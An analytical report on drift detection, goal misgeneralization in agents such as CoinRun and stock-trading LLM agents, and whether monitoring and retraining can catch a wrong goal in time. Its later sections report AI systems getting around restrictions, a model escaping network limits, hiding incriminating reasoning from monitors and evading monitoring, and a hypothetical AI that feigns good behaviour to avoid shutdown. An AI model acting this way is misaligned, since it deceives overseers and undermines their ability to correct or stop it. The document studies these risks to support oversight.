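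The results also weaken the assumption that recent data are the most relevant. The forest trained on everything beat the one trained only on recent examples on eight of the eleven streams. The exceptions were Electricity and the two streams of insect data, and in the main test the adaptive forest was the best of all methods on those three. Responding to drift may therefore help when old data reduce accuracy, though with equal schedules the forest retrained on recent data beat the adaptive forest on all three as well. Some updating was still necessary. On one of the insect streams, the forest trained once on 100 examples scored 19.3%, compared with 58.4% for the forest retrained on recent data.

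Gower-Winter and colleagues caution that results vary a lot from stream to stream and that accuracy can be misleading, although the leading methods kept the same median ranks under a measure that corrects for chance agreement. They also reject the conclusion that detection is pointless. They call its current purpose "misplaced" and argue that researchers should study where and how data change, not only whether they do.

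### When the model recovers before the alarm

Operators sometimes run a separate detector on the errors of a model that already adapts on its own, to learn when something has changed. Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot Paradox*, found that this can fail because the model may adapt and recover before it makes enough extra errors to trigger an alarm.

One experiment tested an adaptive random forest with ten trees on artificial data. Each example had two normally distributed features, and its label depended on whether their sum exceeded a limit. Raising the limit at a chosen point flipped some labels, and the forest's error rate rose by 2 to 50 percentage points, depending on the size of the change. A CUSUM test outside the forest monitored its errors.

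If the jump in the error rate is Δe and the forest takes W examples to recover, the running sum grows to about

W × (Δe − δ)

where δ is the tolerated change, and then it falls again. The test raises an alarm only if this peak, give or take chance fluctuations, reaches the threshold λ. With δ = 0.01 and λ = 25, a jump of 50 points needs about 51 examples at the full error rate. If the forest recovered after 40, the sum would stop at about 20.

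A larger drift makes the CUSUM test's sum grow faster, but it also makes the forest recover sooner. In the experiments, the sum's average peak was about 5 for the smallest jumps, 33 for jumps of 19 to 25 points, and 19 for a jump of 50 points. With λ = 25, the test therefore caught no drifts with jumps under 11 points, 92% with jumps of about 33 points, and only 4% with jumps of 50 points. With λ = 50, it caught fewer than 1% at any size. A threshold of 8 caught nearly all drifts above 15 points but caused too many false alarms once the stream was noisy.

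Minato and colleagues then replayed the streams with parts of the forest switched off. Ordinary learning in the existing trees removed 98.6% of the extra error, while replacing the first tree removed only 0.71%. Tree replacement still affected detection. With λ = 50 and a jump of 33 points, the detector caught 49 of 100 drifts when the forest could not replace trees, 18 when it could replace one, and none when it could replace trees freely. Turning off the internal detectors would therefore not solve the problem, since about half the drifts still went undetected at that threshold.

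The effect depends on the kind of detector. On 1,080 simulated drifts in financial data, the Page-Hinkley test caught none when it monitored the adaptive forest and 932 when it monitored a single Hoeffding tree. ADWIN caught 1,063 with the adaptive forest, because it compares recent averages with older ones instead of adding up errors over a long period. But in a common software library, ADWIN checks for drift only every 32 examples by default, and with that setting ADWIN also missed more than half of the large drifts in the artificial data.

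Real data caused the opposite failure, too many alarms. On a stream of insect data with one gradual drift, Page-Hinkley raised 7 alarms when monitoring a single tree and 86 when monitoring the adaptive forest. Minato and colleagues explain that noise made the forest replace good trees with undertrained ones, whose mistakes then looked like drift. ADWIN also did badly there, with an F1 score of 0.06. Its success on the simulated streams is therefore limited evidence that it works on real data, especially since the models made no errors on those streams before the drift.

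Minato and colleagues could restore detection by using a forest with no internal detectors, but that forest doesn't recover from drift. Page-Hinkley missed none of the large artificial drifts with this forest, but after the largest one the forest's accuracy was about 74.5%, compared with 98.5% for the adaptive forest. They studied mainly abrupt drifts and assumed that each label arrives before the next prediction. They leave open whether neural networks hide drifts in the same way.

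A missed alarm of this kind does little harm to accuracy, because the model has already recovered, but the operator doesn't learn that something happened. The Electricity data may show a similar effect. The 2004 study of DDM found several abrupt rises in the error rate on this data. *Sequential Regression Learning with Randomized Algorithms (2025)* reports that a continuously adapting model's error showed no such rises and settled at around 14.6%, and suggests that the adaptation may be the reason. An error record depends on the model as well as the data, so an operator can't infer from a flat one that the market was stable.

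### What an alarm is still worth

One argument for detectors is that they save computation. The Electricity stream has 45,312 examples, so retraining a forest after every 50 means training it about 900 times. If each round uses all past data, the forest processes about 20 million examples in total. A detector that raised ten alarms would reduce this to ten rounds of training. Gower-Winter and colleagues compared accuracy but not computation, and they retrained less often on some of the larger streams to save time.

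Detectors don't always save training time. In Read's experiments, the ensemble with detectors was the slowest method because it kept destroying and regrowing trees. Even when an error-based detector does save training time, it doesn't reduce the labeling work. The case for detectors is strongest when training takes a lot of compute, labels are easy to get and changes are rare. If changes are frequent, an alarm-driven system retrains about as often as a scheduled one and also has to run the detector.

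The other argument for drift detectors is that an alarm provides information. Gama and colleagues say the advantage of detecting change explicitly is learning how the data-generating process behaves. An alarm can prompt someone to look for a broken sensor or a new kind of fraud. Experts may also need to understand how a system reacts to change before they trust it. Retraining on a schedule, without checking for drift, gives no such prompt and can train a new model on a broken sensor's readings.

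However, a detector that reports only whether the data changed gives the operator little to work with, so Gower-Winter and colleagues want methods that show where and how it changed. Some detectors could already help. If D3's classifier separates old property articles from new ones by the word "residence", that word points to the new editor's vocabulary.

Minato and colleagues suggest letting the outside detector control the model's updates, so that the evidence of a change lasts until the alarm. They have not tested this design. Ordinary learning removes nearly all of the extra errors, so the system would have to delay that learning as well as the replacement of trees, and the model would keep making those errors until the detector had counted enough of them to raise the alarm.

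## Accurate models with the wrong goal

A news filter ruined by drift marks the wrong articles. Systems that act, such as game-playing programs and language-model agents, can also fail by keeping their skills but using them for something their designers didn't intend. This is goal failure, which researchers usually call goal misgeneralization. Their standard example is a simple video game.

### The coin at the end of the level

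*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game CoinRun to test how well trained agents cope with levels they have never seen. A program generates the levels. The agent starts at the far left and is rewarded only for reaching a single coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle on the way kills the agent. Reinforcement learning adjusts the agent so that actions leading to reward become more frequent.

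Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps. The coin was worth 10 points and was always next to the wall at the right end. For the test, they put the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin. "Get the coin" and "go right" had required the same actions in training, so the reward did not favor either. "Go right" was a proxy goal, which leads to the same behavior as the intended goal in training but different behavior in new situations.

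An agent that ignores the coin still runs into it sometimes. In *CoinRun* (2023), which repeated the experiment, the agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small gap may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues made the coin invisible, and their agent's average reward stayed nearly the same. Langosco and colleagues' agents did slightly better than one that couldn't see the coin, so the coin may have influenced them slightly.

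The agents might have been heading for the wall rather than simply going right, since the coin had always been next to the wall. Langosco and colleagues therefore built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. The critic, a second part of the network that estimates future reward during training, had learned a different proxy from the same reward. It gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference.

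More varied training mostly prevented the failure. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent did much better when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. Shah and colleagues trained an agent with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level, and it then collected coins anywhere in the level. It took more variation to help in a maze game, where the agent, a mouse, had always found its cheese in the upper right corner. When Langosco and colleagues spread the cheese over a region around that corner, the agent still went by location until the region was quite large.

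### Separating goal failure from other failures

Shah and colleagues define goal failure without referring to the model's internals. Under their definition of capability, which they call provisional, a model is capable of a task in some setting if it needs little tuning to do the task well there, compared with learning it from scratch. Its behavior is consistent with a goal if it does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal failure occurs when a model in a new setting is capable of achieving the intended goal, but its behavior is consistent with a different goal.

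One of Shah and colleagues' examples shows how this differs from a loss of capability. In a simulated 3D world, an agent had to visit colored spheres in an order it did not know at the start. During training, an expert bot often demonstrated the right order. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that always used a wrong order. The agent followed this bot competently past the obstacles and kept collecting penalties, even though its inputs included the reward it had just received. It did far worse than an agent that moved at random. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it lost capability and got stuck near the edge of the map.

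Goal failure also differs from specification gaming, in which designers reward the wrong thing and the model does well by that faulty measure. In CoinRun, the reward was correct, but the agent scored poorly on it once the coin moved. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the two problems can occur together, because a model can learn the wrong goal from a flawed reward.

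A model's goal can fail without any loss of accuracy. The agent's goal was already wrong before the coin moved, when it performed almost perfectly. Better general skills may not help. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a learned world model and a learned reward estimate. A better world model reduces blunders, but if the reward estimate is biased, it also makes the agent better at reaching the wrong goal.

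### Examples from language models

Shah and colleagues gave DeepMind's language model Gopher ten worked examples of simple sums, such as j + o − 6, in which it asked the user for the values of exactly two unknowns before answering. Gopher then handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly. When a sum had none, as in 6 + 2, it often asked a redundant question such as "What's 6?" before answering. All ten examples were consistent with two different goals, "ask for what you need" and "ask something, then answer".

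InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, is a less clear case. It gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suspect that its training consisted mostly of innocent questions, for which an informative answer was always right. But the raters had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred such advice. If they did, the objective was wrong, and this is not goal failure.

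*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes the closest language-model equivalent of CoinRun. The training set consisted of multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A. Every training example was factually and logically correct, but the model learned to choose by position, and its behavior also changed on data outside the training domain.

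*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) partly explains why training can produce agents that pursue a proxy for the intended goal. The usual method maximizes average reward over the training environments. If one CoinRun level in 10,000 has a misplaced coin, an agent that always runs right loses at most 0.01% of the average reward, and training that stops slightly short of the best possible average may never correct it. The alternative is to minimize the worst regret, the largest shortfall from the best possible score in any single environment, which would be the full 10 points in that level. The paper proves that goal failure can occur under the average-reward objective, even if training comes close to the maximum, but not under the regret objective. In grid-world games, existing regret-based methods were more robust, though they did not always find the policy that the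 theory describes.

### Virtual drift that makes a model fail

The drift surveys do not discuss agents like these, but their definitions apply if we treat the scene as the input X and the right action as the label y. Moving the coin changes p(X), because scenes with a coin in mid-level never occurred in training but are common in the test. The reward has not changed, so the right action in any given scene stays the same. Because p(y|X) is constant, this is virtual drift by the 2013 survey's definition.

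That classification holds if X is the whole level. Suppose instead that the agent sees only its surroundings and has no memory. Once it has passed the coin, the right action in a scene without a coin may be to turn back, which was never the right action in training. But an agent that took the coin when it first appeared would never face that situation.

Gama and colleagues write that only real drift changes the decision boundary and makes the previous model obsolete. In CoinRun, the boundary between right and wrong actions did not change, but the model still failed. Gama and colleagues are describing the true boundary, so their statement applies to a trained model only if the model's boundary matches the true one wherever new inputs arrive. That match can be checked during training only where there are examples.

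A toy case from Shah and colleagues shows how training can leave a rule undetermined. An assistant books flights for a user, Alice, after observing her past choices. It scores each flight by adding up weighted features and searches for weights that reproduce her choices. Alice's true weights are −1 for each unit of cost, −5 for each stop and −3 for flying at night. The assistant happens to settle on +1, −5 and +2 instead. In the table, the first three flights are the options in one of Alice's recorded choices, and the last two are the options in an invented new choice.

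| Flight | Score with Alice's weights | Score with the assistant's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cost 7, non-stop, night (Alice's choice) | −10 | 9 |
| Cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| New: cost 4, non-stop, day | −4 | 4 |
| New: cost 9, non-stop, night | −12 | 11 |

Both sets of weights fit Alice's two recorded choices. Avoiding stops explains both choices, so they don't show whether she likes expensive night flights. In the new choice, Alice would take the cheap day flight, but the assistant books the expensive night one. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity, in which two goals produce the same behavior in training and different behavior elsewhere.

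The goal a model learns then depends on its inductive biases, the kinds of solution its architecture and training algorithm favor. Langosco and colleagues expect a model to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy is simpler or gives more frequent feedback. In one of their games, the agent got points for opening chests with keys, and keys were scarce in training. When they made keys plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chests, although it could use only half.

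Widmer and Kubat's older meaning of virtual drift fits these cases better, because it attributes the drift to the learner's incomplete examples. The 100,000 CoinRun levels varied in almost everything except the position of the coin. This meaning also explains why adding a few levels with moved coins helped, since they supplied the missing examples. But it covers any gap in the examples, including the unfamiliar houseboat article, where a model can only guess. The CoinRun agent did not act randomly in the new levels, and neither meaning of virtual drift distinguishes its behavior from guessing.

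The misleading bot in the 3D world is a mixed case. At the start, the agent sees only a bot setting off toward a sphere. Following the bot was the right action in training but is now wrong, so p(y|X) has changed, which is real drift. After the first penalty, the agent's inputs contain evidence that the bot is wrong. Shah and colleagues consider it acceptable to follow the bot until that point, and count only following it afterward as goal failure.

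### Whether a detector would notice

Gama and colleagues say that methods for real drift can often handle changes in the inputs too. Suppose a CoinRun agent has missed the coin in 5% of 1,000 levels, and then the coins move and it misses 41% of the time, about the rate in the 2023 replication. If every miss counts as an error, the Drift Detection Method (DDM) raises an alarm 38 levels after the move.

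The operator has to record whether the agent gets the coin, though. In training, the agent always got the coin when it reached the end of the level, so an operator might record only whether it reached the end. By that measure, the agent does as well after the coins move as it did in training. A detector that compares inputs, such as D3, could detect that the coins had moved, but it would raise the same alarm for an agent that still went after them.

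| Situation | Kind of drift | What the model does | What the error record shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| News reader buys a house | Real | Repeats answers that are now wrong | A jump |
| Coin moves, operator counts missed coins | Virtual | Runs competently to the end | A jump |
| Coin moves, operator counts unfinished levels | Virtual | Runs competently to the end | No change |
| Bot leads the agent the wrong way | Real at first, then virtual | Follows the bot competently | A jump |
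| Coin stays at the end of every level | None | Runs to the end and gets the coin | No change |

In the last row, the model already has the wrong goal, and no record of its errors can reveal it. Shah and colleagues describe a more worrying hypothetical version with two AI systems. One does what its designers intended. The other has a different goal but behaves well because it would otherwise be shut down and fail to reach that goal. If both produce the same approved outputs in every observed case, no error-based detector can tell them apart.

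### Goal drift within one run

A language-model agent usually receives its goal as text in the system prompt. It then works through many steps, each of which adds messages, tool results and its own actions to the context, the text the model receives as input. Goal drift occurs when an agent departs from its assigned objective during a long run, even though its weights stay the same.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift in a simulated stock market. The agent managed a portfolio for an invented firm, and its system prompt told it either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The two goals required different stocks. News reports and emails then pushed the agent toward the other goal without directly ordering it to switch. The drift score is the share of the budget that the agent puts into stocks matching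 its goal in a run without pressure, minus the share in a run with pressure. If it invests 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2.

Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 random seeds each. When the prompt only stated the goal, scores after 30 steps ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents assigned to maximize profits, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those assigned to minimize emissions. Telling the agent to ignore the other goal completely reduced drift in every case.

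Another test required the agents to pursue profits as a temporary means, then return to cutting emissions once the fund reached a set size. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after phases of 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens (pieces of words). Its only failure was keeping some stocks it should have sold. The other agents also drifted more by keeping old stocks than by buying new ones.

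Length alone doesn't seem to explain the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with one long message repeating a single token, most drift scores were much lower. When they kept the user's messages and replaced the agent's replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of such replies. They conclude that agents increasingly copy the patterns in their context, but call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

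*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the pressure test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With stronger wording in the prompt, every model stayed at or near zero drift for 30 steps except GPT-4o mini, which was included for comparison. Each model then took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and usually increased it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal within the next 10 steps.

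All the takeovers in this test started from a single GPT-4o mini run, so the results may depend on its details. Models recovered much better in a second environment, where the agent prioritized emergency room patients. Its assigned goal was to put insured patients first, but it was pressured to treat the sickest first, so an agent that drifted was arguably behaving better. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that coding agents drifted more readily in one direction than the other. It names three likely factors: the model's values, outside pressure and the amount of accumulated context.

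Goal drift in agents happens over a different period than the drift described in the surveys. A data stream can drift throughout the time a model is in use, usually because the world changes. An agent drifts within a single run. At each step, the input X is the entire context so far, and p(X) at step 50 differs from p(X) at step 1 because the context has filled up, partly with the agent's own actions. The system prompt still states the goal, so the right action for a given context has not changed. Goal drift is therefore virtual drift within a run, and much of it is self-induced.

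A detector that compares days can miss a change that happens within each run. Suppose an agent makes 40 decisions per run, always gets the first 30 right, and gets 20% of the last 10 wrong. It averages two errors per run, so its error rate is 5% on the first day and 5% a year later, and the detector finds nothing. Grouping the errors by step number shows the change. A fresh context returns the agent to step 1, but restarting a news filter doesn't adapt it to the reader's new interests.

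Two of Shah and colleagues' games show the same contrast. In one, monsters chased the agent, which could collect apples for points and shields for protection. It trained on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always around, and was tested on episodes of 200. In the longer episodes it often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. The change there happened within each run. In the other game, the agent never stopped learning and its environment never reset. It earned points by cutting down trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. As it got better at cutting, it felled nearly all of them, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time before it learned to cut sustainably. As in a data stream, learning and change shared one continuous timeline, although the agent itself caused the change.

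Some apparent drift has other causes. GPT-5-mini struggled to follow its goal fully under a less explicit prompt, but followed it consistently when the prompt said that the whole budget, including existing holdings, had to go into matching stocks. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) argues that a single drift score mixes at least two failures. The goal may be missing from later contexts, or the model may lose the link between the goal and the object it concerns, even though both are present. The first failure resembles Widmer and Kubat's case of a learner whose recorded features leave out something relevant.

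An agent should also change its behavior when its instructions change. Menon and colleagues edited the system prompt after 15 steps to name the opposite goal, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old one. The same persistence had counted as a success in the pressure test. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reports that evaluators still have no standard criterion for goal drift, and that distinguishing it from acceptable adaptation, such as a change of priorities after new intelligence, remains an open problem. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that goal drift builds up from steps that each look plausible, so examining single actions may not help much.

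### Whether these systems have goals

One objection is that the word "goal" credits these systems with too much. The CoinRun agent is a network that turns pixels into moves, and "it runs right and jumps over things" seems to describe it fully. An agent that fails to sell old stocks may just be overlooking them. Shah and colleagues' definition is broad enough to cover image classifiers. One system for judging skin lesions was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. Shah and colleagues suggest that its goal in the new setting was to detect rulers, but most people would say it had learned a misleading correlation.

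Researchers can measure what a system does under new conditions without settling whether it has a goal. Arike and colleagues measure where the money goes and say they make no claims about the agents' internal states. Langosco and colleagues propose a test of whether the word "goal" is useful. They compare two explanations of an agent's path, that it is heading for some location or that it follows a fixed rule for reacting to its immediate surroundings, and check which predicts the path better. They tried this on scripted paths in a small grid. The path that led reliably to the wrong place had a 99.99% probability of coming from a goal-directed agent, and the path that imitated a loss of capability had a 6.7% probability. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments.

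*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) gives evidence that such behavior has a structure. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to find objects of a certain color and shape in small mazes, some with one target and some with two in succession. They then tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first in 100 attempts per pair. Nothing in training required these choices to be consistent. For each agent, they gave every object a score, so that the chance of preferring one object to another depended only on the difference between their scores. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

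An agent that reacted haphazardly to unfamiliar objects would not be this predictable, though a list of scores doesn't prove that it has a goal. The preferences also depend on the setup. Brown and Young's agents tended to choose by shape more than by color, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

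## Can monitoring and updating catch a wrong goal in time?

An operator who can't tell what goal a model has learned may still be able to correct the model each time it does something wrong. The drift surveys recommend this for wrong predictions. In *Low stakes alignment*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2021) makes a strong case for relying on it with AI systems that might act against their designers' intentions. His argument depends on the same cycle of acting, checking and retraining, though he was not writing about data streams.

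### The case for correcting as you go

Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. In that case, we care only about the system's average behavior over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. When the inputs change, the system may behave badly for a while, but continued training on the new inputs will eventually adapt it, and the total harm done in the meantime is small. Designers don't need to foresee every difficult situation before release, because they can train on situations as they occur.

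The formal version uses two quantities. The most that any single action can cost, assuming the system behaves well afterward, is ρ. The latency, k, is the number of actions between an event and the first decision by a model trained on it. Over T actions, the aim is to lose no more, compared with a system that has the intended goal, than an amount on the order of

ρk√T

Christiano calculates the total loss by adding up the loss from each action. The loss from an action is the value of the future if the system acts well from now on, minus its value if the system takes the action it chose and acts well afterward. Training can penalize each of these losses. If the training loss function is convex (bowl-shaped), a standard result in online learning limits their sum to the order of √T over T actions. Neural networks don't have convex loss functions, but Christiano expects something similar to hold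 as long as training can find a model with the intended goal about as easily as one without it.

If an action can cost at most $1 and the latency is 100 actions, the formula gives $100,000 for a million actions, ignoring a constant factor, or 10 cents each. For 100 million actions it gives $1 million, or 1 cent each, so early mistakes matter less the longer the system runs. But if one action could cost $10 million, the formula would give a trillion dollars for the first million actions, which is too high to offer any protection.

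Christiano presents the low-stakes setting as an easier problem to solve first, and he doesn't claim that the world is like this. He also starts from a perfect measure of how good each action is, which no operator has. To rely on the loop against a wrong goal in practice, an operator needs four things to be true:

- The failure shows up in something the operator monitors.
- It shows up soon enough for the operator to act.
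- The harm done before the correction is tolerable.
- Updating the model corrects the failure.

Whether updating corrects a wrong goal depends on how training works. Catching the goal in time depends on the monitoring and on what the model can do.

### Rare failures among ordinary errors

Suppose an agent takes 1,000,000 actions and makes ordinary mistakes in 2% of them, or about 20,000. By chance, that count varies with a standard deviation of √(1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 140. Ten additional goal failures would raise the count by only 0.07 standard deviations, even if the operator recorded all ten as errors. A control chart such as DDM raises its alarm at three standard deviations, which would take about 420 extra errors.

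The ten failures would be easier to find if they came together, which could happen if one unusual situation lasted for a while. At a 2% error rate, ten errors in a row are almost impossible by chance, so a detector that compares short stretches of actions would raise an alarm. If the failures were scattered over a million actions, no stretch would look unusual.

An operator can also inspect individual actions. Suppose auditors check a random 1% of actions and recognize every goal failure they check. On average, they will catch the first failure after about 100 have occurred. They have a 50% chance of catching at least one of the first 69 failures and a 5% chance of missing all of the first 298. If only ten failures occur in a million actions, the audit has a 90% chance of finding none of them. At that failure rate, the agent would take about ten million actions to reach 100 failures. Checking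 10% of actions reduces the average to 10 failures, but the auditors must then examine 100,000 of every million actions.

Instead of choosing actions at random, auditors can have an automated monitor score every action and then review the most suspicious ones. If the top 1% contains 80% of the goal failures, the auditors catch one after 1.25 failures on average. But a monitor's scores reflect what its builders already consider suspicious. Similarly, the bank's fraud investigators missed a new scam because they checked only payments that the classifier flagged. A small random audit alongside the monitor is slow to find failures, but it doesn't depend on anyone's guess about what they look like.

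Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms when goal failures are rare. Suppose 10 in a million actions are goal failures, and a monitor flags 90% of them along with 1% of all other actions. It raises 9 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones. If every alert pauses the agent and asks the user for a decision, users may start approving everything without looking. A stricter threshold might reduce the false alerts to 100 but would also miss more failures. Drift research is useful here because it routinely measures delay, missed changes and false alarms together. A developer that reports only the share of failures its monitor caught leaves out the false alarm rate, which determines whether the monitor is usable.

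Monitoring most of what a model does is possible but takes a lot of extra computing. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that OpenAI's new safety monitoring uses 20% more computing. The operator must also choose what to score. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes agents that work for hours or days and take steps that each look acceptable but together produce a result nobody would approve. An error-based detector that scored each step separately could find no error in any of them.

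An agent with access to computer systems might interfere with its own monitoring, which a defective item in a factory can't do. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) covers a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems by the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research, who found weaknesses including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The news site Transformer reports that OpenAI says its model GPT-6 Astra is much harder to monitor than earlier ones and can manipulate its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information. A flat error record is weaker evidence of good behavior if the system can influence what is recorded.

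### From the first failure to the fix

A model can have the wrong goal for a long time before it does anything wrong, as the CoinRun agent did before the coin moved. No detector can shorten that period, because there is nothing yet to detect, so detection delay is best measured from the first harmful action. If the model's first few failures are minor, the operator can learn from them. But the first situation in which a proxy goal and the intended one lead to different actions may also be the one in which the model can do the most damage.

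Correction also takes time. *Low vs high stakes alignment*, awestover's later restatement of Christiano's setup, suggests a lag of one to three months between collecting data and deploying a model trained on them. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day would take 300,000 to 900,000 in that time. At ten goal failures per million actions, it would fail three to nine more times before the updated model arrived, even if the operator understood the first failure immediately.

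An operator doesn't have to leave the model running during those months, since stopping it is much faster than retraining it. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on 20 September 2026, a research model that OpenAI was training got around network restrictions and reached a public chatbot, although it was supposed to work offline. The monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

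Drift researchers measure detection delay up to the alarm, but here most of the delay came afterward. At an assumed rate of one action every ten seconds, an agent would take 90 actions before the alert and another 900 before the stop. An automatic stop would prevent most of these actions, but every false alarm would then halt an expensive training run. That trade may be worth making only if the model can reach outside systems.

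People must also remain able to stop the system. Christiano's low-stakes condition requires that AI systems can't quickly corrupt the training process or take control of resources from people. If they try, people must have time to collect data and retrain them before anything irreversible happens. Shah and colleagues' hypothetical system, which behaves well only because its operators could otherwise shut it down, would be dangerous where this condition fails. Its first visible failure might come after people could no longer correct it, when a faster detector would not help.

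### A limit on mistakes is not a limit on harm

Online learning theory offers some guarantees that hold even if the inputs change in the worst possible way. The halving algorithm is a simple example. Suppose there are a million candidate rules for the right behavior, and one of them is always correct. For each decision, the algorithm follows the majority of the rules that have made no mistakes so far. Whenever the majority is wrong, at least half of the remaining rules have made a mistake, so the algorithm discards them.

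After 19 mistakes, at most 1,000,000/2¹⁹ ≈ 1.9 rules remain. Since the number of rules is whole and the correct rule is never eliminated, only that rule is left. The algorithm therefore makes at most 19 mistakes, no matter how long it runs or what order the inputs arrive in. It needs no drift detector, because the correct rule stays the same and a change in the inputs can only affect when the remaining mistakes happen.

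This guarantee limits the number of mistakes to 19 but doesn't limit their cost. The operator loses at most $19 if each mistake costs $1, but a single mistake could cost $10 million. The guarantee also doesn't limit when mistakes happen. The algorithm can make 18 in its first week and the last one ten years later, after the operator has come to trust it.

A cautious version can avoid all mistakes by asking a person whenever the remaining rules disagree. But each answer may eliminate only one rule, so in the worst case it asks 999,999 questions. A sensible compromise is to follow the majority when a mistake would do little harm and ask when it would do a lot. That requires the operator to know in advance which decisions are high-stakes, but a model with a wrong goal may do damage through an action that looked routine.

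In setting out the rule for choosing a label, the 2013 survey by Gama and colleagues assumes equal costs of misclassification. Under that assumption, the number of errors also measures harm, so counting errors is enough. If instead each of the 20,000 ordinary errors cost $1 and each of the ten goal failures cost $100,000, the goal failures would make up 0.05% of the errors and 98% of the cost.

The survey by Gama and colleagues advises ignoring outliers, by which it means strange data such as a faulty reading, not an action by the model. If the same advice were applied to goal failures, the monitoring and updating loop would disregard a single disastrous action as noise. That would make sense for minimizing average error, but it would be wrong for the operator.

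Drift researchers could reply that the loop works with any loss function, so the operator can give serious mistakes more weight. How much this helps depends on the detector. A CUSUM test raises an alarm at the first loss larger than its threshold. ADWIN needs values between 0 and 1, so the worst possible loss becomes 1 and ordinary losses shrink to nearly 0. With a window of 1,000 examples and δ = 0.002, ADWIN would need eight of these worst losses in a row before it raised an alarm. With either detector, the alarm comes after the first loss, and the operator must already have thought of the failure to give it more weight.

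A better reply is that operators can make a situation low-stakes by cutting off a model's internet access, limiting its spending, or requiring a person's approval for anything irreversible, each of which lowers ρ. The limits have to cover the whole period before a correction, not only each action. A cap of $100 per payment still allows a loss of $1 million if an agent makes 10,000 payments before anyone intervenes.

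Access matters more as models become more capable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level of cybersecurity capability. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Such a model can be high-stakes even if its average error rate is low.

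Small steps can also add up to great harm. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. AI systems could still cause great damage in that world if people couldn't understand what the systems were doing. If each of a thousand changes removes 0.1% of what remains of something valuable, only 37% is left. Retraining doesn't help here because no one recognizes any single change as a mistake. A limit on the harm from each action is therefore useful only if someone can recognize the harm.

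One reader of Christiano's post later commented that existing techniques had basically solved the low-stakes problem, citing as support that many AI disaster scenarios now involve an abrupt and irreversible change. This is optimistic, because slow deterioration is hard to recognize. But if the reader is right, the important question is whether the settings in which companies use their models are low-stakes.

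### Pausing and withholding models in 2026

OpenAI's July 2026 account describes a loop much like the one in the drift surveys. The company gave a few employees access to a model it had built to work on its own for long periods, and monitored its use. The model sometimes got around restrictions to finish its tasks, which tests before deployment had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions better during long runs, and added a monitor that reviews a whole run and can pause it and alert the user. It then restored limited access.

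In ordinary offline learning, testing ends when a model goes into use. In the loop the surveys describe, testing continues during use, and going back to an older model is a normal step. That view helped OpenAI here, because the problem appeared only in use. The company also describes a trade-off between catching problems and raising false alarms. It deliberately made the first version of its safeguards conservative, and has since tuned them to interrupt users less without weakening them.

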